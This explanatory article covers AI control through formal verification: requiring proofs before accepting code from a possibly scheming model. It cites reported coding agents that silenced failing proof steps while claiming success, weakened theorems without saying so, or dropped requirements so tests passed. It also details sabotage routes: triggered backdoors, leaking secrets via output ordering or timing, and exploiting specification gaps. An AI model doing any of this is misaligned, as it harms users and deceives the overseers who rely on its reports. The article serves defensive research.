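# Requiring machine-checked proofs for code written by an AI model that may be sabotaging it

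## Proof as a condition for accepting code from an untrusted author

In formal verification, engineers state what a program should do as a mathematical formula, write a proof that the program does it, and have a computer check the proof. For decades they have used it to catch mistakes such as a wrong index or a forgotten case. AI models now write more and more software, and some researchers want to use the same method against a model that plants bugs or backdoors on purpose. Under their rule, code from the model goes into use only if it comes with a proof of its correctness that a machine has checked.

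The proof requirement is a form of AI control, meaning safeguards that are meant to hold even if a model works against its developers. Many such safeguards monitor the model while it works. The *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a survey of research priorities in AI safety, describes monitors as common and useful but imperfect and open to attack. It lists proofs that AI-written code has particular safety properties among the methods that might one day give the kind of assurance engineers expect for jet engines. It also states that current techniques cannot give strong assurance about the behaviour of a frontier model itself. A proof requirement does not need that assurance, because its theorems are about the code, which is an ordinary program with a fixed text, and nobody has to understand how the neural network that wrote it works.

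An *untrusted author* is a model whose code developers handle as if the model might be trying to cause harm, whether or not it is. They most fear a *scheming model*, which pursues aims its developers do not share and hides this from them. The main appeal of requiring proofs is that developers can do so without first finding out whether the model is scheming. This is hard to find out because models can now often detect when they are being tested, according to the *Singapore Consensus 2026*, which makes test results less trustworthy.

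### The largest number in a list

Take a function that receives a list of whole numbers and returns the largest. The *implementation* is the code that does the work. With L for the list, n for its length and m for the answer, it might look like this:

```
m := L[0]
k := 0
while k < n:
    if L[k] > m then m := L[k]
    k := k + 1
return m
```

The *specification* is a formula that fixes which answers are acceptable for each input. Debian's *maximum.dfy*, an example file from the source code of the programming language Dafny, contains one for exactly this function. In the notation above it comes to:

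n > 0 ⟹ ( m ∈ L and, for every i with 0 ≤ i < n, L[i] ≤ m )

This means that if the list is not empty, the answer is one of its elements and no element exceeds it. The caller is responsible for the condition on the left, the *precondition*, and the author for the condition on the right, the *postcondition*. The postcondition needs both halves, because without "m ∈ L" the function could return any number that was large enough, and without the other half it could return any element. Together they allow only one answer, because if two numbers meet the postcondition for the same list, each is at most as large as the other. The example file also includes this uniqueness theorem.

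Few specifications are that tight. The introductory guide to Dafny has an absolute-value function whose only postcondition is that the result is not negative, so a function that returns 0 for every input also satisfies it. *Specification freedom* is the range of different behaviours that satisfy the same specification.

A *proof* is a chain of logical steps from the text of the code to the formula. The loop is where the work lies, because nobody knows in advance how many times it will run. So the author supplies a *loop invariant*, a statement that should be true before every pass. Here the invariant is that m is an element of L, that k is at most n, and that no element before position k exceeds m. The *verifier*, the tool that decides whether a program meets its specification, then has to establish the following:

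1. The invariant holds at the start. The value of m is L[0], which exists because the list is not empty, and no elements come before position 0.
2. A pass through the loop preserves it. Suppose the invariant holds and k is below n. If L[k] exceeds m, then m becomes L[k], and every earlier element, being no larger than the old m, is smaller than the new one. If L[k] does not exceed m, then m stays as it was. Either way no element up to and including position k exceeds m, and k goes up by one.
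3. The postcondition follows when the loop ends. The loop stops once k is no longer below n, and the invariant keeps k from going above n, so k equals n. The elements "before position k" are now the whole list.

Dafny also checks that the loop ends and that no index falls outside the list. It never runs the function, and its proof holds for lists of any length.

Now let a dishonest author add a line: whenever the list contains one secret number, return L[0]. The verifier has to establish the postcondition on that path too, and it can't, because the postcondition is false there for any list with a larger element further along. It rejects the program. Nobody had to spot the extra line, guess the secret number or form an opinion of the author. (The same author could still make the function absurdly slow, since the formula has no clause about time.)

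The user of the function still has to trust the software that checks the proof. In proof assistants such as Lean and Isabelle, a *kernel* checks every step. *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes Lean's kernel as the minimum machinery for building expressions in Lean's logic and checking them. Kernels have had faults, but they are small enough for experts to study. Dafny and Verus, a verifier for Rust, instead translate the program and its specification into queries for an automatic solver. Philipp (2026) points out in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* that a verdict from Verus therefore depends on the solver and the translation software, both of which are large and change quickly.

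The *trusted computing base* is everything unproved that must be correct for the guarantee to hold. For the list function in Dafny, it contains the formula, the verifier with its solver, the compiler and the underlying machine, but not the code's author.

### Proof-carrying code

Leaving the author out is an idea from the 1990s. Operating systems of the time could run a user's program much faster if they let it into their own core, but a bad program there could corrupt the whole machine. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, proposed a way to let such programs in without knowing anything about who wrote them. (The "kernel" of their title is the core of the operating system and has nothing to do with the kernel of a proof assistant.)

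The receiver publishes a safety policy. The sender writes a program and a proof that the program obeys the policy, and sends both in one file. The receiver uses the program's instructions to compute a formula that, if true, means the program obeys the policy, and checks that the enclosed proof proves that formula. If it does, the program runs with no further checks.

One of their examples is small enough to follow. An operating system keeps a table in which each entry has a tag and, eight bytes further on, a data word. A user's program may read both, but it may write the data word only if the tag is not zero. The program in question has seven instructions and adds one to the data word whenever the tag permits. The receiver works backwards through the instructions and adds a condition for each access to memory. With r for the address of the tag, and *Pre* for what the operating system guarantees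 when it starts the program, the result is:

*Pre* ⟹ readable(r + 8) ∧ readable(r + 8 − 8) ∧ (tag ≠ 0 ⟹ writable(r + 8))

The expression "r + 8 − 8" appears because the program computes the address of the data word and then subtracts 8 to get the address of the tag. On a machine with 64-bit arithmetic, the proof must also justify the claim that this equals r. Checking the whole proof took 1.4 milliseconds.

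An attacker gains nothing useful by tampering with the program or its proof. Changing the program almost always changes the formula, so the old proof no longer fits. If an attacker changes both the program and the proof and they still pass the check, the new program obeys the policy. The checker was about five pages of C. It took between one and three milliseconds to check each of four packet filters, small programs of 8 to 47 instructions that pick out network traffic. The filters then ran about ten times faster than interpreted filters, which had to check every step during execution.

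The usual alternative to a proof was a cryptographic signature, which establishes who sent the code. In *Proof-Carrying Code*, Necula called signatures weak because they depend on personal authority, and even trusted people make errors or act maliciously. The same objection applies to accepting code because a well-regarded model wrote it.

The receiver still had to trust its own software, a problem Appel (2001) raised in *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code*. In one implementation, the program that computed the formula to be proved had 23,000 lines of C, and a bug in it could make a valid proof prove the wrong formula. Appel instead defined the processor's instructions directly in the logic, which makes that program unnecessary. The definitions took about 1,600 lines for a large subset of one real processor's instructions.

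But proofs were hard to produce, which held the idea back. Necula and Lee named automatic proof generation as one of the most serious obstacles to wide use, and it remained one for a long time. AI has changed this quickly, and the untrusted author can now do the laborious work of writing the proof. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs*, an April 2026 post by a researcher on a verified compiler, reports that a coding agent wrote a 7,800-line correctness proof in about four days. A comparable proof had taken the researcher several months by hand.

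Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, explicitly applied this idea to AI safety, noting that a machine can check a proof whatever the aims of the AI that wrote it. They wanted far more than safe code, including hardware that refuses to run any program without a proof, and they called this the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. One can require a proof before accepting a parser or a file server without adopting that larger proposal. They also argue that even the most powerful AI cannot prove a false theorem. That is right about logic, but the proof checker is software and can have bugs, and Appel's 23,000 lines are a fair example of how much code can be involved in connecting a theorem to the program it is supposed to be about.

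In *Proofs, Not Prayers*, von Hippel proposes a more modest version, in which the AI is asked for a program and a proof that the program lacks certain vulnerabilities, and a theorem prover checks the proof. Von Hippel acknowledges that this does nothing to stop a model from teaching someone to make a chemical weapon, since there is no theorem to prove in that case, and that it costs more than having no safeguard.

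### A billion tests

Most developers decide whether to accept code by testing it, so the proof requirement has to be worth more than a larger pile of tests. Against a deliberate author it is. Suppose a function takes one 64-bit number and misbehaves on exactly one of the possible values. There are 2⁶⁴ of them, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. A billion tests on randomly chosen inputs hit the bad one with probability

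10⁹ / 2⁶⁴ ≈ 5.4 × 10⁻¹¹

or about 5 in 100 billion. At a billion tests per second, a tester would need some 400 years for an even chance of finding it. If the function takes two such numbers, the count of possible inputs is the square of what it was. A proof like the one for the list function covers all of them at once.

Real testing works better than picking inputs at random. Testers try the empty list, zero and the largest number the machine can hold, and fuzzers, which generate test inputs automatically, can steer towards code they have not yet reached. These methods work because honest mistakes tend to occur where programmers get confused. A saboteur, however, chooses where to put the bug, and one that has seen the tests can place it to avoid them.

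Even honest mistakes can survive a great deal of testing. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had escaped detection for years. According to a Russian-language news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the researchers converted existing fuzz tests into specifications, and Claude proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes makes the program fail. The attempt turned up hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. Nobody is known to have hidden those bugs, and a deliberately hidden bug should be even harder to find by testing. A proof covers every input only within its stated assumptions, such as the 64-megabyte limit here.

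A proof, like a test, checks only the requirements that somebody wrote down. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by quietly dropping the requirement to store the data. The database still passed its tests because they did not check storage at all. A proof would have caught this only if the specification had required storage. Lorica also describes lean-zip, a compression program whose specification does include the essential requirement that decompressing compressed data returns the original, for any data and any compression setting.

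### Authors who wanted their proofs to be true

Verification has a strong industrial record. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* reports that seL4, an operating-system core with a proof of correctness, took about 20 person-years, and that CompCert, a C compiler with a proof that its optimisations do not change what a program does, took about three. Lorica (2026) notes in *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* that Amazon Web Services also uses verification, and that Leo de Moura, who created Lean, now works there.

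All of this work came from people who wanted their proofs to be true. When such an author notices that the specification allows a program that is clearly not what was intended, they tighten the specification. They report a bug if the verifier accepts something it should not, and they keep a list of the assumptions they made to get past hard steps so that they can return to them. A dishonest author would keep quiet in all three cases. The record is therefore good evidence that people can prove things about real systems and that doing so removes honest errors, but it is much weaker evidence about what the tools will stop when the author is trying to get sabotaged code accepted.

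The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which try to mislead the user or exploit bugs. It groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs and programs with the malicious ones. For everyday honest work, a pair of check marks in the editor is enough. Against a serious attacker, it recommends writing the theorem statement in a trusted environment and checking the submitted proof against it there.

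Philipp adopts a similar stance for a system in which AI agents write all the code and proofs. The design has to hold even if one of the agents behaves like an adversary rewarded for a passing verdict, though the agents need not be malicious in any targeted way. There is already some reason for this precaution. Philipp cites an industrial report of a coding agent that silenced failing proof steps with an assumption and still reported success, and *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* warns that models sometimes weaken a theorem without mentioning it, to make it easier to prove. A model could do either without scheming, simply because it has learned to seek a passing verdict. A scheming model would presumably make its result look more convincing, so these incidents are better read as a lower bound on the problem.

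### The order of the work

A defender who requires proofs must first decide what they should establish, since a proof that a program has no memory errors does not prevent it from sending a password to the wrong person. Someone then has to write this down as a specification, review it, and freeze it so that the untrusted author cannot change it. When the proof arrives, the defender checks it with tools that the author cannot influence. Almost every useful program also contains code with no proof, at least where it interacts with files, networks and users, and this code needs other safeguards. The defender must also secure the build, because a proof about one program is no help if the machine runs another. Once all of this is in place, the defender can plant defects, see which of them get through, and use the results to judge where the requirement is worth imposing.

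## Choosing what the proof must establish

A verifier that accepts a program has proved only what the program's specification requires, which can be close to nothing. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 solve programming exercises using an earlier project's method, in which the model writes its solutions in Dafny. On one set of exercises, Dafny accepted 99.1% of 1,640 programs, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. The model wasn't cheating, since the sample solution in its prompt had none either. Dafny had proved that these programs terminate and are well formed, but nothing general about whether their answers were right. A defender who asks an untrusted author only for "verified code" may get proofs that establish no more than this.

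### One permitted output

The strictest limit a specification can put on outputs is to allow exactly one for each input. S(x, y) means "y is an acceptable output for the input x", and f is the untrusted author's program. A *trigger* is an input on which a sabotaged program does something other than what its users want, like the secret number in the list function.

Suppose the verifier has proved S(x, f(x)) for every x, and S allows only one output for each x. Let t be any input that the author might have picked as a trigger, and let g be an honest program for the same task. Then:

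1. S(t, f(t)) holds, because the proof covers every input, including t.
2. S(t, g(t)) holds, because the honest program meets the specification too.
3. S allows only one output for t, so f(t) = g(t).

So f returns the honest answer on its own trigger. Since t could be any input, f and g agree everywhere.

The argument assumes that the machine runs f, not some other program. It also depends on the following premises, and a dishonest author needs only one of them to be false.

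- The checker accepts only true theorems. If it has a bug, the author may be able to submit a "proof" of S(x, f(x)) for a program that violates it.
- The theorem covers every input the program will meet. A precondition takes inputs out of the theorem. The list function promises nothing about an empty list, so its author can do anything there. Other verified code has to prove that a list is not empty before passing it on, but unproved code does not.
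- The program finishes. Some verification methods establish only that *if* a program finishes, its output is acceptable, and a program that runs forever on its trigger passes such a check.
- S allows only one output for each input. If it allows two, the author can return one of them as a rule and the other when the trigger appears.
- The permitted output is the one users want. A formula for the smallest element of a list is as tight as a formula for the largest, and if someone has mixed them up, the proof guarantees a wrong answer nearly every time. When the untrusted author wrote the formula, the mix-up may itself be the sabotage, which is why people have to review it.
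- Only the output matters. The theorem is about the value that f returns, and it holds equally well for a program that takes a microsecond and one that takes a week.

Whether S allows only one output is itself a theorem that a machine can check:

for all x, y₁ and y₂: S(x, y₁) ∧ S(x, y₂) ⟹ y₁ = y₂

No program appears in it, so a defender can prove it before the untrusted author has written any code.

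### Measuring what a specification leaves open

When a specification allows several outputs, it helps to know how many. The specification freedom at an input x is

F(x) = log₂ (number of outputs y for which S(x, y) holds)

and its unit is the bit. One permitted output gives 0 bits, two give 1 bit, and every further doubling adds another. The absolute-value function whose only postcondition is that the result is not negative has 63 bits of freedom at every input, if its results are ordinary signed 64-bit numbers.

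Bits are a sensible unit because an author who can choose among N outputs can use the choice to send a message of log₂ N bits to anyone who sees the output and knows which message each output stands for. McIver and Morgan derived the same limit from information theory in *A probabilistic approach to information hiding*. They considered an instruction that sets a public variable to any member of a set, without specifying which, and showed that the most it can reveal about a secret variable is the logarithm of the set's size, or the whole secret if that is smaller. They call an insider who leaks secrets through an agreed code of this kind a "mole".

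Sorting is a good example because its usual specification looks complete. It requires that the output be in order and contain the same elements as the input. For whole numbers that is enough to fix the output, since two equal numbers are interchangeable. For records it isn't. Take ten employee records to be sorted by department, all from the same department. Every arrangement of them is "in order", so the specification allows

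10! = 3,628,800 outputs, and log₂ 3,628,800 ≈ 21.8 bits

Suppose the program publishes the names in this order and withholds the salaries. The order of the names can carry 21.8 bits about the salaries while the sort still meets its specification. If the sorting code could read a 256-bit cryptographic key, it could leak the whole key in twelve such lists.

The amount of freedom the specification leaves depends on the input. Ten people split evenly between two departments leave 2 × log₂ 5! ≈ 13.8 bits, and ten people in ten different departments leave none. A defender should assume the possible input that leaves the most freedom, because the code's author, or an accomplice who supplies the data, may be able to arrange it.

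The remedy is to require a *stable* sort, which *A bargain for mergesorts* (Cohen and Sakaguchi, 2024) defines as one that always keeps elements of equal rank in their input order. This leaves no freedom in the output order. The number of records ahead of any given record must equal the number with smaller keys plus the number with the same key that came earlier in the input, and the input alone determines both counts.

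Most published correctness proofs for sorting leave stability out, according to Cohen and Sakaguchi. Those proofs weren't written to guard against sabotage, and proving stability for each optimised variant is laborious. Cohen and Sakaguchi found a shortcut for mergesort, which works by repeatedly merging sorted lists. If one replaces every merge with plain concatenation, a stable mergesort has to return its input unchanged. They used this to prove several variants stable, including highly optimised ones. So proving stability is practical, but whoever sets the proof requirements has to include it.

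The number of bits an author can convey doesn't measure how much harm it can do. One bit is enough to do harm if the output is "grant access" or "refuse". The author of a compression program has far more freedom than that if the specification requires only that decompression return the original data, which is all that a round-trip theorem like lean-zip's establishes on its own. The compressed file could then be needlessly long or contain extra material that the decompressor ignores. Whether that matters depends on who sees the file.

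Even a key generator, which must not return the same key every time, can have a specification that allows only one output for each input. The defender can make the random bits an input, drawn from a source that the code's author does not control, and have the specification define the key as a function of those bits. This keeps the key unpredictable to outsiders without letting the author choose it.

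### Other properties a defender can require

Complete functional specifications are hard to write for large programs, and developers often settle for something less. The table compares the usual candidates.

| Property | What it rules out | What a dishonest author could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | Reads and writes outside the memory meant for the data | Return any wrong answer |
| Absence of crashes | Division by zero, failed checks and similar errors | Return wrong answers or never finish |
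| Functional correctness | Outputs that the specification does not allow | Choose among the allowed outputs, and vary the running time |
| Termination | Endless loops | Finish after a thousand years |
| Completeness | Refusal of inputs that the program should accept | Accept inputs it should refuse, unless another clause forbids it |
| Resource bounds | Use of more time or memory than stated | Vary time and memory below the bound |
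| Secrecy | Public outputs that depend on secrets | Return wrong answers, or leak through channels outside the model |

Memory safety and absence of crashes are attractive properties to prove because they can be stated in nearly the same way for every program, without specifying what the program is for. Proving them removes many of the vulnerabilities that outside attackers use. It does much less to prevent sabotage by the model that wrote the code, since an access check with no memory errors can still let the wrong person in.

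Completeness, the requirement that code accept every valid input, is easy to forget. A login routine that rejects everybody satisfies the specification "if it accepts, the password was right", and so does one that locks out the administrator on a date its author chose. Replacing "if" with "if and only if" fixes this. Philipp notes that a proof checker whose specification covers only the proofs it accepts could similarly reject valid proofs on a hidden trigger.

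The login routine is an instance of a general pattern, and *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the standard terms for it. A *safety* property forbids something bad, and a *liveness* property requires something good to happen eventually. The paper's example of a safety property is that a system may not write to the network after reading from a file. A program that does nothing satisfies this property. Safety properties are often easier to write down, but a defender who requires proofs of only these leaves the model free to sabotage by omission.

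Some of these properties follow from others. For example, a proved bound on running time rules out endless loops. But a proof that the outputs are correct does not in general show that the code keeps secrets or finishes within a given time. For seL4, the operating-system core with a correctness proof, Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe separate results for functional correctness, access control, secrecy and worst-case running time.

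### Secrecy and the comparison of runs

Secrecy differs from the other properties in the table because nobody can judge it from one run. Suppose a program prints 4, and the last digit of the user's secret PIN is 4. This may be a leak, or the program may always print 4. The answer depends on what the program would have printed if the PIN had been different.

The standard definition, from Goguen and Meseguer in 1982, is *noninterference*: what users with high clearance do must have no effect on what users with low clearance see. For a program with a public input p and a secret input s, where pub(...) stands for the public part of the output, it comes to:

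for all p, s₁ and s₂: pub(f(p, s₁)) = pub(f(p, s₂))

The formula mentions f twice, with different secrets, so it compares two executions. Clarkson and Schneider developed a general theory of such conditions. They call the record of one execution a *trace*. An ordinary property is a condition that each trace meets or fails by itself, while a *hyperproperty* is a condition on the whole set of traces a system can produce. A limit on mean response time over all runs is another hyperproperty, because whether one slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the others are. The overview *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (2025) gives further examples, including robustness and conditions on what the participants in a distributed system can know.

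Ordinary verifiers can still prove many hyperproperties through *self-composition*. The engineer writes the program out twice in sequence, renaming every variable in the second copy, and then proves that if the public variables of the two copies agree at the start, they agree at the end, whatever the secrets were. This reduces a claim about two runs of the program to a claim about one run of the doubled program. Clarkson and Schneider prove that the method extends to any safety-like hyperproperty that a fixed number of runs can refute. With k copies, for instance, an engineer can show that a system that splits a secret into k shares never gives out all of them across its runs.

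Some versions of noninterference ignore whether the program finishes, so an author could leak one bit by making it loop forever when the secret has a certain value. Strict noninterference, however, is too strong for a login routine, which has to reveal whether the guess was right. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (2014) discusses weaker policies that permit the release of chosen facts or limit the rate of leakage. Each such exception gives an untrusted author a channel, so it should be as narrow as the task permits.

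### The refinement paradox

The usual route from specification to code is *refinement*. A specification permits a set of behaviours, and each step towards the code may remove some but not add any. This preserves every ordinary property, because each remaining behaviour was already acceptable, but it doesn't preserve secrecy.

In an example from Clarkson and Schneider, a specification lets a system output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit h. The possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever h is, so by this standard the specification keeps the secret. A program that always outputs h is a correct refinement of the specification, but it reveals h completely. Jeremy Jacob pointed out the problem in the 1980s, and it became known as the refinement paradox.

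*A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (McLean, 1994) makes the point more generally. A specification that permits every behaviour leaks nothing, because anything a low-level user sees is compatible with anything the high-level users may have done. But one of its refinements copies each high-level input to a low-level output. McLean stresses that removing possible outputs is enough to create a leak, even if the implementation details introduce no new channel.

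An honest programmer could do this by accident. *Putting Strong Linearizability in Context* (2019) discusses a published design for a stack, a last-in-first-out store, that several threads can use at once. The design refines the specification of an ordinary stack. Yet a program that keeps a secret when it uses the ordinary stack can leak it when it uses this one, if an adversary controls the order in which the threads run.

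For an untrusted author, the paradox is an opportunity, since the author decides which permitted behaviours survive. This is the same freedom that let the order of ten names carry salaries. It also has the same remedy, which is to remove the freedom from everything that the public can see. The defender can state this as a condition on the specification alone:

for all p, s₁, s₂, y₁ and y₂: S((p, s₁), y₁) ∧ S((p, s₂), y₂) ⟹ pub(y₁) = pub(y₂)

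In words, the public input alone must determine the public output. If this holds, every program that meets S satisfies noninterference, whatever its author intended, because its outputs are among those S permits. Clarkson and Schneider's example fails the condition because it permits both 0 and 1 for the same secret. The condition is closely related to *observational determinism*, which requires a system to look deterministic to a low-level user. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* notes that programs with this property are immune to this kind of attack because refinement preserves it.

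Uniqueness by itself is not enough for secrecy, though. A specification that requires a program to print the password permits exactly one output.

Morgan (2007), in *The Shadow Knows*, instead changed the meaning of refinement. The method tracks the set of values that a secret could still have, as far as an observer who knows the code can tell, and a refinement step may not shrink this set. Replacing "choose any value for v" with "set v to h" would cut the set to a single value, so the step is invalid. A specification can therefore keep its freedom without allowing the code to leak the secret. But the method needs a special logic, and Morgan had to assume a strong observer who remembers every earlier public value and sees which path the program took. For most components that an untrusted author writes, removing the freedom looks simpler.

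### Time and power

McIver and Morgan remark that the refinement paradox isn't really a paradox. Refinement doesn't preserve speed either, and nobody finds that strange. An ordinary functional specification relates inputs to outputs. It doesn't cover running time, which depends on things absent from the formula: the compiler, the processor and whatever else the machine is running.

A program that checks a password might stop at the first wrong character or check every character. Both versions give the same answer on every input, so they satisfy the same specification of the output, even one that allows only one answer per input. But the version that stops early takes slightly longer when more of the leading characters are right, and someone who can measure the difference can find the password one character at a time. For eight lower-case letters, that takes at most 8 × 26 = 208 guesses, while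 blind guessing could take 26⁸, or about 209 billion. Honest programmers have written such code without noticing the leak, and a dishonest author could deliberately make any function's running time depend on any secret it handles.

seL4 shows how far a secrecy theorem can reach without touching this problem. Its noninterference theorem is about the core's actual C code, all 8,830 lines of it, and according to NICTA (2013), the Australian research centre that developed seL4, the theorem doesn't cover timing channels.

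*Constant-time verification* lets a proof address part of this problem. It treats the sequence of branches a program takes and the memory addresses it uses, which mostly determine running time, as if they were public outputs. It then requires noninterference for them, meaning that two runs with the same public inputs must produce the same sequence of branches and addresses, whatever the secrets are. The password check that stops early fails this test because the number of times its loop runs depends on the stored password. The version that looks at every character passes, provided the password's length is public.

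Despite its name, the method doesn't measure time, and it misses several problems. Some processor instructions take longer for some numbers than for others. A compiler can turn code without secret-dependent branches into code that has them, which is a reason to check the compiled program. Philipp lists analyses that check compiled programs up to a bound on the length of execution. Others on the list look for leaks from speculative execution, in which a processor runs ahead on a guess, or for timing leaks in the hardware design. Constant-time code may also be very slow for certain *public* inputs, so a saboteur could bring a service down without using any secret, and only a resource bound addresses that.

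Leaks through power use are even harder to rule out. The electricity a chip draws varies with the values it processes, even when every branch and address is the same, so a constant-time proof gives little assurance against an attacker who can attach a probe to the device. Defending against such an attacker takes a model of the particular hardware and measurements on it. A defender may reasonably leave this out for a server in a guarded building, but leaving it out for a smart card would be a serious gap.

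### Djinnlang

Henniger, Chong and Amin (2026), in *Djinnlang*, built a programming language around the uniqueness argument. The programmer writes only specifications. A conventional translator turns each one into a set of Dafny theorems with empty proofs and a function with an empty body, and an AI model fills them in. For every function, the model has to prove that:

- any two outputs that satisfy the specification for the same input are equal;
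- at least one output satisfies it for every permitted input;
- its own implementation satisfies it.

The paper's first example is finding the largest number in a list, with the same two-part postcondition as before. Djinnlang won't compile a function without a uniqueness theorem, which is optional in ordinary Dafny. Henniger and colleagues present this as a very thorough form of AI control because it formally guarantees that the model has no control over a program's output, though the model keeps some control over performance.

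The uniqueness theorem also catches gaps in the specification. If the programmer writes an "if" without an "else" and nothing else covers the remaining case, the output there is unconstrained and the proof fails. In a specification for printing whole numbers, a position that is off by one would leave the first character unconstrained, and the proof would fail again. But the theorem can't catch a formula that allows only one output but the wrong one, such as a formula with 100 where the rule for extracting a digit needs 10. A redundant line requiring every character to be at most "9" exposes that error, which is why Henniger and colleagues recommend stating the same requirement in several ways.

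Some tasks need an artificial rule to become unambiguous. A Sudoku puzzle may have many solutions. An empty grid has about 6.7 × 10²¹, so "return any solution" would leave about 72 bits of freedom in the output. The Djinnlang version requires the solution that comes first in dictionary order. Similarly, the specification for a compression program requires that decompression work and also fixes how well the program must compress.

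Henniger and colleagues gave three specifications to two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra: the Sudoku solver, the compressor, and an interpreter for a small programming language. Both models proved all 256 theorems and implementations required. The finished programs differed enormously in speed. On a set of hard Sudoku puzzles, Claude's optimised solver took 0.13 seconds and GPT-6 Astra's took 47.8. Before optimisation, GPT-6 Astra's solver had not finished after 900 seconds, and its compressor crashed because it ran out of stack, a part of memory whose size Dafny's logic does not limit. All of these programs had complete proofs. (The cheaper result was the slower one: at list prices GPT-6 Astra's work cost about $47 and Claude's $1,026.)

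Nothing suggests that either model was slow on purpose, but the spread shows how much running time can vary while the proofs still hold. An observer who can measure running times to the millisecond and will wait up to 900 seconds could in principle receive log₂ 900,000 ≈ 19.8 bits per run, nearly as much as from the order of ten tied records. Henniger and colleagues say that a verified implementation can still leak a key through timing, and that a model could write deliberately slow code for certain inputs. They plan to add bounds on running time to the language, but expect highly timing-sensitive code to stay out of its scope.

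Specifications can also be long. The Sudoku specification is 70 lines, against 76 to 448 lines of code in the various solutions, but for a larger program this advantage can almost disappear. Djinnlang's own translator, which Henniger and colleagues also wrote in Djinnlang, has 4,088 lines of specification and 4,715 lines of implementation. The specification is deliberately repetitive, and much of it consists of procedures and error messages, but somebody still has to read it all. A model also drafted the specifications for the three test programs, which the researchers then checked carefully. If the model were untrusted, most of the protection would depend on that check, because the uniqueness theorem holds the model to whatever the specification requires, including any mistakes in it.

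Djinnlang does not support concurrency, where the order of events may differ from run to run. Henniger and colleagues consider reconciling concurrency with unambiguity an open problem. Users also have to trust the translator, Dafny and its solver, and the unproved code that handles input and output. Henniger and colleagues write that if the verifier or the software around it fails, users are at the mercy of an unsupervised model.

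## Writing and reviewing the specification

Whoever writes the specification decides what the proof will establish. A uniqueness theorem shows that the specification allows only one output for each input, but not that this output is the right one. Somebody has to check that by comparing the specification with what the users want. A machine can't do this alone, because what the users want exists only in ordinary prose and in their heads.

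### Who should write it

Having a person who understands the task write the specification keeps the untrusted model away from it, but people make a lot of mistakes in formal languages. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) audits CLEVER, a collection of 161 small programming exercises in Lean, each with a human-written specification as the model answer. The paper lists 80 of these specifications as wrong, and CLEVER's creators accepted all 80 findings. AI agents did better on the same exercises. Given several attempts, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a valid specification for 98.8% of them, although the agents themselves judged what was valid and the researchers only inspected the results.

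An untrusted model can search the specification for mistakes that a person made by accident. If the specification omits a case, the model can exploit the gap as easily as if it had created it. Mistakes that make the specification too strict do less damage, because correct code then fails the check and somebody finds out why.

Developers could instead have the specification written by a *trusted model*, one they have reason to think is not scheming, often because it is too weak to scheme successfully. It is cheaper than an expert and, on exercises like CLEVER's, possibly more accurate. But a weak model will miss things on harder tasks, and the stronger, untrusted model that writes the code may be better at finding those omissions than the weak model was at avoiding them.

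The untrusted model can also draft the specification and leave the review to others. This is the weakest arrangement, because the model can choose where to leave a gap and how to make it look natural, and reviewers have to find it among clauses that are mostly right. That holds even though the model may well be the most capable writer available.

Two independent drafts of the specification make the reviewer's job easier. The reviewer tries to prove that both allow the same outputs. If they don't, they differ on some input, and a person can say which draft is right. CLEVER scores models similarly, by requiring a proof that the model's specification is equivalent to the reference. Sosso and colleagues criticise this as a scoring method, partly because 13 of the exercise descriptions had more than one reasonable reading, so a good specification could fail. For a defender, such a failure is useful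 because it reveals an unnoticed ambiguity that someone can then ask about. Sosso and colleagues also point out that two specifications that no program can satisfy are equivalent to each other, so the reviewer should rule that out first.

On this evidence, it is sensible for a person to state the intent, a trusted model to draft the formal specification, and someone else to look for flaws in it. The untrusted model would see the specification only once any change to it requires a new review.

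### Six steps for one function

Vempaty and colleagues describe a weak specification for a function that returns the largest number in a list. The postcondition requires the result to satisfy a condition named MaxCorrect, but despite its name, MaxCorrect accepts any number that isn't negative. A program that always returns 0 therefore has a valid proof, even though 0 is the wrong answer for the list [5, 3, 7]. A six-step review would catch this flaw more than once.

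1. **State the intent.** Before anyone writes a formula, the person who needs the function describes it in prose, with examples and awkward cases. Here that might be "return the largest element of a list; the caller promises that the list is not empty".
2. **Formalise it.** The writer turns each requirement into a clause and records which clause covers which requirement. In the weak version, no clause makes the result an element of the list, and none compares it with the other elements.
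3. **Attack it with counterexamples.** Somebody who didn't write the formula tries to find a wrong program that satisfies it. "Return 0" takes a few seconds to think of.
4. **Run mutation tests.** A *mutation test* makes small deliberate changes to a program and checks whether the specification or the tests reject the result. Take the honest program from the start and reverse its comparison, so that it returns the smallest element. If the list holds only non-negative numbers, the weak specification accepts this too, while the full two-part postcondition rejects it. Some changes are harmless: a loop that starts at position 1 instead of 0 gives the same answer for every list, and a good specification should accept it.
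5. **Run it on known good and bad outputs.** For [5, 3, 7] the specification should accept 7 and reject 0, 5 and 8. The weak one accepts all four. The outputs 5 and 8 are worth including because each tests one half of the full postcondition.
6. **Freeze it.** The reviewed text goes somewhere the untrusted author can read but not write.

A reviewer who skims a postcondition and sees the misleading name "MaxCorrect" may think they have read the requirement, when the requirement is in a definition elsewhere.

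Models often don't write a separate specification unless required to. On one set of programming exercises, Dafny accepted 99.1% of a model's programs, but Vempaty and colleagues found that only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a postcondition that referred to anything in a separately defined specification. On two harder sets, the shares were 2.7% and 2.3%. Their check looks for a postcondition that mentions a condition or function from the specification file, and it takes less than ten milliseconds.

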